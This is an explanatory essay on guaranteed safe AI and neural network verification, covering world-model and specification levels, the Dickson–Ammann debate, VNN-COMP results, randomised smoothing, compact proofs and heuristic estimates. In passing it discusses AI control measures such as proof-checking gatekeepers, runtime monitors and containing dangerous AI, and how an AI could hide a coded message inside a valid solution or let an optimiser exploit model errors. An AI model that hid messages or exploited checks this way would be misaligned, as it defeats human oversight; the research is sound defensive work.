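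The framework drew on earlier proposals by some of the same people. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposed starting with the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in memory chips. Engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors, and use physics to prove that they work as specified and reveal any tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, using the proofs about the parts to prove that the whole system works. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds.

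Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, is related to Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model. Drexler pictured a safe AI system as interacting parts that separately write the specification, solve the problem and check the solution, so the part that proposes a solution does not also approve it.

### A worked example

Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm in a warehouse, and each movement of the arm is one step. The world model has three states: normal operation, a near-miss, in which a person is within the arm's reach, and harm. From normal operation, the arm enters a near-miss with probability 0.01 per step. From a near-miss, the next step either harms the person, with probability 0.001, or returns the arm to normal operation. The specification requires the probability of harm over 1,000 steps, starting from normal operation, to be at most 2%.

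Here the verifier needs only arithmetic. The arm can harm someone on a given step only if it was in a near-miss just before, and the probability of that is at most 0.01. A near-miss then leads to harm with a probability of 0.001. The probability of harm on any one step is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Adding this up over 1,000 steps gives at most 1%, which meets the 2% threshold. This bound is close to the exact probability in the model, which is about 0.98%.

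If the probability of harm from a near-miss is really 0.003, the bound becomes 3% and the arm no longer meets the threshold. The original calculation was correct and the arm behaves as it did before, but one number in the model was wrong.

A company could easily make this error. If the true figure were 0.003, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 1,000 near-misses without an injury (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and the arm would take about 100,000 movements to produce that many near-misses. A cautious engineer would use a range instead of a single figure. If good evidence puts the probability between 0.0005 and 0.0015, the verifier can use the upper end, which gives a bound of 1.5%. The arm then meets the threshold even though nobody knows the exact probability.

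A model can also be wrong because it omits something. This one has no state in which the arm drops a box on someone outside its reach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of *n* steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

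Strictly, this requires each step's chance of error to be at most ε given that no earlier step has failed. Without that condition, adding up the probabilities gives the slightly weaker bound 1 − *n*ε.

If ε is 1 in 100,000, the chance that the robot arm's model is wrong at some point in 1,000 steps is about 1%. Adding the 1% chance of harm when the model is right gives just under 2%, which barely meets the threshold. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the model has about a 63% chance of being wrong at some point, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps, so a company that wants the same guarantee for 100 times as many steps needs a model that is wrong 100 times less often. Partly for this reason, the paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

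The formula shows how an error rate weakens a guarantee, but not how an engineer could estimate ε. Data from past operation can show how often the model's predictions failed under familiar conditions. They provide much less evidence about events that have never happened, where an omission from the model is most likely to matter.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if researchers succeeded in building them:

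| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
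| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0, the developer has made assumptions about the world without writing them down, while a level 5 specification needs no assumptions about the system's surroundings. An example of a level 5 specification is the rule that a payment program sends money only to listed accounts. Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee, but few properties that matter to people hold in every possible world.

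Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. According to the paper, handwritten models would probably be too inaccurate for an AI system that deals directly with an economy or an ecosystem. A language model could help by writing the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code with random choices that experts can read and correct. Another option is to learn a range of theories from data and weight each theory by how well it explains the data, as Bengio proposes for his predictor.

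Deriving everything from physics would take an immense amount of computation, and even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not include. However, an engineer can use different levels of model for different parts of a system, such as a very strong model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby.

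People are among the hardest things to model. A program that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself be a form of AGI, and probably too complicated to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that the model list what people might do rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier check that the specification holds in every listed case. For a delivery vehicle, the list could include every pedestrian moving in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof would not depend on a model of human psychology, but it would hold only if no pedestrian exceeded that speed.

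This kind of caution can leave a system with few actions it is allowed to take. On a crowded pavement, a vehicle that must be able to avoid every pedestrian, whatever they do, might hardly move. For an AI system that talks to people, the list would have to include everything a reader might come to believe or do after reading a message, and almost no message would be safe in every case. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considers the framework poorly suited to chatbots, and to problems that depend on individual people's actions unless these average out over a large population.

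### Eight levels of specification

The paper ranks specifications in the same way:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system |
| 3 | Handwritten in formal language, for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Written in logic, with neural networks that link some human concepts to physical states |
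| 5 | Assembled from parts that an AI system wrote and people audited |
| 6 | Handwritten in formal language, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete statement of everything people might want in every situation |

Engineers routinely work at level 3 when they require a robot not to collide with anything or a drone to stay within a certain area. A requirement that an AI system never harm anyone is much harder to write. Suppose a dispatch system sends the only available ambulance to the more serious of two emergencies, and the other patient dies. She is worse off than if the system had sent the ambulance to her, but no worse off than if there had been no ambulance service. Whether the system harmed her depends on which comparison the specification uses. People can disagree about which comparison is right, but a formal specification has to define harm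 in advance for every case.

A chatbot's advice poses a further problem, because whether it causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what a neural network believes.

One response is reward learning, in which an algorithm learns the specification by inferring what people value from their choices. But the same choices often fit several sets of values, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that for most kinds of data even an unlimited amount would not be enough to identify the right one. A person who takes the same train every morning may enjoy the journey or just need to get to work. A related method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person and the AI system as players in a game with a shared goal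 that only the person knows. This gives the system a reason to ask questions and accept correction, but it still needs assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

Developers can also avoid having to define harm in general. An engineer can specify that a car as a whole must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show one. Ammann recommends specifying only which states a system must avoid, and stating its task separately. The grid operator would then need to define a blackout, but not everything that customers want from electricity. The paper lists other limited but useful properties, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in certain places.

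Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing. People who test a chatbot can judge each answer as it comes and change their minds later, but a proof about all future answers requires defining in advance which answers are acceptable.

A simplified definition of harm is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. For example, a hospital's planning system might have to keep recorded complications below 2%. If the system searches widely for efficient plans, it might discharge patients before their complications appear, and the hospital would meet its target while patients became sicker. Recorded complications may have been a reliable measure for years because nobody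 was searching for ways to lower the number without improving care.

The same search can exploit errors in the world model. If the robot arm's model underestimates the danger of fast movements, a controller that looks for the quickest permitted plan will tend to choose fast movements. Plans whose danger the model underestimates are the ones most likely to pass and look unusually efficient, so this can happen without any intention to deceive. An error rate that engineers measured while people operated the arm could therefore be too low once an AI system plans its movements.

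The paper concludes that specifications for powerful systems must be very accurate. It suggests using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which is right. Designing the specification to exclude too much, or the world model to overstate danger, also leaves less room for specification errors. Neither precaution helps if the world model omits a route to harm altogether.

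### Eleven levels of verifier

Most of the verifier scale consists of increasingly thorough testing:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, which allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | A program that uses the system's responses to choose new inputs that might fool it |
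| 5 | The same, but the program also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A probabilistic search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, but guided by internal states towards the likeliest failures |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
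| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues state that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes methods at level 6 or 7, which only converge to a correct bound. They set no minimum level for world models or specifications, and instead sort existing research programmes into those that qualify, those that might and those that do not.

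A high level on one of the three scales does not make up for a low level on another. The calculation for the robot arm is short enough for anyone to check, so it reaches level 10, but it gave the wrong answer when the model contained the wrong number. Likewise, a perfect proof about an opaque simulator shows only what happens in the simulator.

The paper proposes making verification practical by training AI systems to do most of it. One system would translate mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements, and another would try to prove them. Both would then train on the successful proofs. These systems would learn only from mathematics and computer science and act only on a proof checker, which, according to the paper, should limit their ability to seek power. Engineers could also divide a large system into components, prove a limited claim about each and combine the results.

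A verifier can check a large model's solutions without examining its weights. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes a gatekeeper that requires the AI system to supply both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and that lets the solution through only if the proof is correct. This avoids proving anything about the AI system itself, but the proof still needs a model of what the solution will do.

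An AI system might also hide something in a solution that meets the specification, such as a coded message in the less important measurements of a bridge design. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. Few engineering problems have a single correct solution, however. An engineer could create one by asking for the cheapest design and adding a rule for ties, but proving that no cheaper design exists may be much harder than proving that a design is safe. Ammann also offers a weaker version, which only limits how much information the choice of solution can carry.

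### Dickson's case against the framework

Andrew Dickson argues in detail against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He first argues that a proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be extremely valuable even without advanced AI, so if such proofs were practical, some should already exist. He says none exist for any engineered system in the physical world.

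The successes of formal verification are much narrower. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck to verify software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered faults in the program, but not a short circuit in the computer or the landing as a whole. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. A mission with a 50% chance of failure would therefore still have about a 40% chance of failure with perfect software. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they rely on AI and their makers have a strong financial reason to prove them safe. Their engineers use formal methods, but no company sells a car with a proof that it will not crash.

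The dangers that people fear most from AI are even harder to model. Dickson argues that to determine whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

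He doubts that AI will solve this in time. Experts have already spent millions of hours on models of physics and biology, and an AI system with the abilities of a human expert would only add more hours of the same work. A system far beyond human ability might succeed, but the danger would already be present by then.

Even with a correct proof, a buyer would still need to know whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The user of an online chatbot is even less able to check which system is producing the answers. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection.

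A guarantee does not require an exact simulation, though he often argues as if it did, and his case is stronger without that demand. A sound model must include every route to harm, and to be useful it must also rule out most of the harms that cannot happen. Engineers can build such a model for a bridge because they know which forces act on it and how large those forces can become. Nobody knows enough about a new virus or a persuasive message to rule out much, so a model of either will probably omit some routes to harm or include so many that almost nothing could be shown to be safe.

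### Ammann's reply

Ammann agrees that guarantees concern a model and not the world, and that the framework can't promise complete safety. Her main reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 43. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about its starting point, as long as it covers every possible starting point.

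Ammann gives a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind as an example of useful simplification. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, so the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. That was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error. The example therefore shows that a rough model can support good performance in a task where mistakes don't hurt anyone, but not that it can support a guarantee.

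Her proposal for viruses is more ambitious. She argues that scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect a person by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. They would model the contact within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it cannot distinguish a helpful virus from a harmful one.

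This is far less work than simulating a body, but it still requires reliable predictions for every pair of proteins. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this kind of proposal demands the equivalent of "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The specification also doesn't cover every danger, since a DNA sequence could encode a poison that harms people without infecting them. Ammann concedes that the full system she has in mind, which would also design and store antibodies against dangerous proteins, is beyond current abilities.

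In the comments, Omohundro proposes a simpler approach: a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. This replaces a requirement about outcomes with a rule about outputs, and engineers are much better at proving that a machine follows such a rule. The machine would no longer need a model of the human body, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and research on new sequences would have to wait for its approval.

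Ammann also relies on monitoring. While a system is running, a monitor can compare events with the world model's predictions and switch to a backup controller if they differ. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape, therefore went too far in objecting in the comments that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But a monitor helps only if the first sign of error appears while there is still time to reach a safe state, which is plausible when a temperature drifts but not when a virus is released.

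Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system and tamper-resistant hardware to show that nobody has altered the system. This would reduce the need for inspection, although people would still have to trust whoever made the hardware.

The disagreement about timing is partly about which task is the bottleneck. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and produce examples that expose its gaps, much as they already help programmers. AI systems have become far better at mathematics since both wrote, but this supports her view only in part, because no tool can reject a world model for omitting a route to harm in the way that a proof checker can immediately reject a bad proof.

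Dalrymple and colleagues offer a broader argument that good enough models must be possible. An AI system that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for such planning. But a planner needs only one route that works and can adapt when something goes wrong, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. Capable planners could therefore exist even if nobody could write a model complete enough for a proof. The paper's other reply, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong, is sound. Assumptions that are written down can still be false, but outsiders can challenge them.

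### Where the framework applies, and what exists so far

Ammann considers the framework most suitable for well-understood, non-chaotic areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. She sees it as a way to contain AI systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly but cannot yet discover new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could discover such principles might find a way to cause harm that no existing world model includes.

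The critic from the workshop complains in the comments that advocates cite well-understood, closed areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are important. This is a fair criticism of the overall case. Guarantees for many separate uses could still make society much safer, for example by protecting water supplies and power stations from attack, but they would not make a general assistant safe, and companies might continue to sell one.

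Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight possible applications, which vary greatly in difficulty. These are four of them:

| Application | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating computer code | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security faults | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Self-driving cars | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core for unexpected situations | The car, other road users, the road and the weather |
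| DNA synthesis | Refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or poisons | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilising the climate | Keep the climate stable and ecosystems healthy | How the climate responds to different interventions |

These are descriptions of problems, and none of the eight has a numerical bound. The same critic called the research programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects would serve as tests. ARIA has since dropped its next round of funding for physical systems, so that programme will produce fewer such tests than its founders planned.

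A demonstration on an electricity grid would need a specification, a world model, a verifier and a numerical bound on risk. In Britain, for instance, the grid runs at about 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. The specification might require that the probability of the frequency dropping below 49.5 hertz be at most 1 in 1,000 per year. The world model would describe the generators and lines, give a range for demand, and assume that no more than two lines fail at once. The verifier would have to prove the bound for every level of demand in that range and every pair of failed lines. A storm that brought down three lines would fall outside the guarantee, so the operator would also need evidence of how often such storms occur.

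## Bounds computed from a network's weights

If a neural network controls an electricity grid, a proof about blackouts needs a limit on what the network will output at every level of demand. Engineers can't test every level because there are infinitely many. But a trained network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so an engineer who has the weights can calculate a limit that holds for a whole range of inputs at once.

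### Calculating with ranges

A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In the networks that researchers verify, this function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider the unit

*h* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*),

where *a* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Doubling *a* gives a number between 0.8 and 1.2. The total is smallest when 2*a* is smallest and *b* is largest (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5), and largest in the opposite case (1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1). Both totals are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and *h* lies in [0.5, 1.1].

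Interval propagation repeats this step for every unit, layer by layer, up to the outputs. Suppose the network classifies road signs. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, the network classifies every input in the range as a stop sign. The bound is sound, and computing it takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

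However, the ranges are often much too wide. Suppose a later unit subtracts *h* from itself. The true answer is always 0, but the intervals give a range from 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, because they don't record that both copies of *h* have the same value. This example is artificial, but the same problem arises in real networks because units in the same layer share inputs, so their values are related, and later units routinely subtract some of them from others.

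In the example, the width of the range doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. If every layer doubled it, 20 layers would multiply it by about a million, even if the true range did not grow. For a deep network not trained with verification in mind, interval propagation alone usually gives a vacuous bound.

A verifier can get tighter bounds by describing each unit with a formula in the network's inputs. It then records *h* as 2*a* − *b* and computes a difference of exactly zero. The formulas stay exact until the verifier reaches a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. If that input *z* lies between −1 and 1, no single straight line describes ReLU(*z*), so the verifier encloses it between two lines, such as (*z* + 1) ÷ 2 above and 0 below. At *z* = 0 the lines are 0.5 apart, although the true value is 0. These gaps also accumulate with depth, but usually more slowly than the errors of plain intervals.

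### Splitting a problem that is too hard

When a verifier cannot prove a property for a whole range, it can divide the range and try again. Suppose the specification requires *h* − *h* to stay below 0.5, but a verifier using only intervals computes an upper limit of 0.6, which is too high. Halving the ranges of *a* and *b* produces four smaller regions, in each of which the range of *h* is 0.3 wide. The difference is then at most 0.3 in every region, which proves the property for the whole range. If the verifier had failed to prove the property in one region, it would have divided only that region further. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, continues until the verifier has proved the property for every region, found an input that violates it, or run out of time.

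Tighter bounds require many more regions. To prove that the difference is at most 0.01, the verifier would have to cut each range into 60 slices, which makes 3,600 regions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² regions, a number with more than 900 digits. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the uncertain ReLUs. In one branch *z* is at least 0, in the other it is at most 0, and in each branch a single line describes the ReLU exactly. Even so, *n* uncertain ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ branches.

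Good bounds let a verifier discard most branches early, but no known method avoids an explosion in the number of branches in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that show why. One of the competition's organisers translated logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small ReLU networks, so that answering the verification question also solves the puzzle. Computer scientists know of no algorithm that solves all such puzzles quickly, and most doubt that one exists.

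### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition compares verification tools on equally expensive rented computers, with a time limit for each problem. It is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 sets. These examples show the range of sizes and properties:

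| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice meets fixed rules throughout given ranges of five flight measurements |
| Predictions for running a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | When demand varies slightly, the prediction breaks physical and operating limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
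| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change, from a single pixel to the whole image |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools settled all 186 collision-avoidance problems within about two minutes each. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished.

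A success rate of 94% is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose problems adapt them to what the tools can handle. For example, the designers of the vision transformers reduced them to two or three layers, cut the number of attention heads and replaced a standard normalisation step to make verification easier. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

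The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems includes image generators with up to 68 million weights, but only five numbers vary in the input, so a verifier can split the input range directly. VGG-16 is even larger, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

Language models are far beyond this scale. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering experiments have 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards but 50 times the size of VGG-16 and about 90,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the competition. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a 1,000-token answer would therefore have to follow the bounds through 1,000 runs, compared with one run in the image problems.

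Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the label stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. The corresponding figures for another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, were 57.2% and 35.5%. Widening the first network raised the share of problems that timed out after 1,000 seconds from 6.6% to 14.3%. Computation time and loose bounds are therefore already obstacles for networks trained to be verifiable.

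These proofs are also not yet quantitative guarantees, because they don't give a probability of failure in use. The 66.0% is the share of test images around which the verifier proved a small safe region. To turn it into that probability, a developer would need to know how often real images resemble the test images and how often they change by more than 2/255.

### Mistakes by the verifier

Tools must supply any counterexample they report, which the organisers check by running the network, but they do not have to supply a proof when they report that a property holds. The organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

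One set of problems contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods in order to catch false proofs. Rounding also causes trouble because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while a real chip rounds after almost every operation. An output very close to the limit can therefore fall on either side of it.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. Its success suggests that AI can speed up the development of verifiers, but it also makes checkable evidence more important, because a user who distrusts AI-written code has little reason to trust an AI-written verifier. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every tool to issue a proof that a separate program can check, as provers for ordinary code already do.

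### Why "close to this input" suits images better than text

Most of the image problems rest on the reasonable idea that a classifier should give two pictures the same label if nobody can see the difference between them. The size of the change in each pixel is a crude measure of visible difference, but it works for very small changes.

Text has no comparable measure of small changes, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Adding "not" to a medical instruction can reverse its meaning, and two requests for the same dangerous recipe may have no words in common. A specification that covers all texts within three edits of a request would therefore include requests that deserve different answers and omit most rewordings of the original.

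Language models represent tokens as lists of numbers, and a verifier can define a small region around such a list. But most points in that region correspond to no text, so a proof about them may be irrelevant to anything a user could type.

The competition's safeNLP problem set uses a more careful version of this approach. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one about asking chatbots whether they are human and the other about medical questions. They produced variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model converted each variant into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the variants. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

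The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A new rewording may therefore land outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may land inside it. Even a perfect proof would show only that the classifier's answer stays the same across the box. A chatbot could be consistent and still be unsafe, for example if it explained how to make a nerve agent however the request was worded. Faster computers would not solve this problem, because there is no specification of safe behavior to check the model against.

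### Smoothing a model with random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the weights. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The network together with this procedure is the smoothed model. Suppose the noise in each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives its most common answer with probability *p*, which is more than one half. The smoothed model then gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

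*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below with probability *p*. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values.

The formula works because changing the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the inputs that produce the most common answer from all the others, and the shift goes straight towards that boundary. Even then, that answer has a probability above one half until the shift reaches *R*.

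If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. When input values range from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value from 0 to 1 without altering the answer. But VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, and an attacker who changed all of them equally could move each by only 0.003 before leaving the guaranteed region, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

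The guarantee is probabilistic because the developer has to estimate *p* from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies produce the same answer, the developer can say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. Ten times as many copies would increase the radius only to about 2.2. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also obscures the input, which tends to lower *p*.

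The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer who releases the network without the noise loses it. The smoothed model must run the network many times for each answer, but the method works on networks of any size and with any kind of unit.

For language models, the obstacle is again the specification. A developer could replace random words instead of adding noise to numbers, but the guarantee would then cover only a limited number of replaced words, and that number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Long answers are also rarely identical word for word, so someone would have to decide which answers count as the same before choosing the most common one.

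### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

General-purpose verifiers treat every network in much the same way. Someone who understands how a particular network computes its answers might find a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights the procedure it learned in training.

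Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a stronger property than stability near one input.

The trained models used a simple procedure. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each number in the input receives. In these models, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and the model then copied the number that received the most. Other parts of the model had almost no effect.

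Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this understanding to different degrees. Each strategy is a program that takes a model's weights and calculates a limit, together with a mathematical argument that the limit can never exceed the true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. These are four of the strategies:

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proven |
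|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together, assuming the worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for adding related quantities | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first strategy requires no understanding of the model, but it has to check all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. The second relies on a property of one-layer transformers of this type. If the model is correct on certain simplified versions of an input, containing only its largest number, its last number and at most one other, it must also be correct on the input itself. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. The third strategy shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but loses far more accuracy.

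The relevant figure for safety is the failure rate. The model's true accuracy is 99.92%, so it fails 0.08% of the time. An accuracy bound of 95.3% allows a failure rate of 4.7%, nearly 60 times higher, and the third strategy allows 29.8%. Even for a model that compares four numbers, the shorter proofs could not show that it meets a strict risk threshold.

Some of the short proofs replaced a table of attention scores with a simpler table containing only its dominant pattern. The bound was tighter when a model's real table was closer to that pattern, even among proofs of the same length, so a more faithful explanation gave a better proof. Gross and colleagues could not similarly shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, and they suspect they did not understand that part of the model well enough.

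The most serious obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention table is the product of four smaller tables, and simplifying each one leaves a small error with no visible pattern. These errors largely cancel in the real model, but without an explanation of the cancellation, a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound worthless. This is the same problem as with *h* − *h*, except that nobody knows a short reason why the answer should be close to zero, and Gross and colleagues think that often none exists.

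*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations. A researcher who claims to know how a model works turns the claim into a proof program, and a tight bound from a short proof supports the claim. This is useful even if the bounds never become tight enough for safety, because it penalises explanations that merely sound plausible. For large models, the first obstacle is that nobody has a comparably complete account of how one works.

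### Estimates that give up proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed accepting heuristic arguments in place of proofs. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in a 2022 paper on what they call the presumption of independence. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from a system's structure by treating the parts as unrelated, and the estimate changes if someone finds a connection between them.

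Suppose that 100 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, add up inside a network. If nothing else is known about the errors, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will typically be around 0.1. A heuristic estimate that assumes this is much tighter, but it is wrong if all the errors have the same sign.

The presumption of independence also fails for *h* − *h*, where it would give a spread of values around zero. A researcher who notices that both terms are the same unit adds this fact to the argument and revises the estimate to exactly 0. Similarly, if an estimate of the chance that two monitors both fail treats them as independent, it should rise once someone discovers that they share a gap in their training.

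A heuristic estimate is not a sound bound, because it may omit a relevant fact and so can be too low even when every fact in it is correct. Later discoveries cannot overturn a proof, by contrast, as long as its assumptions hold. Heuristic estimates are appealing because they might remain informative for networks so complicated that every feasible proof is vacuous.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

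Such arguments can be used to estimate how often a model does something too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was the model predicting a particular token as the most likely next one.

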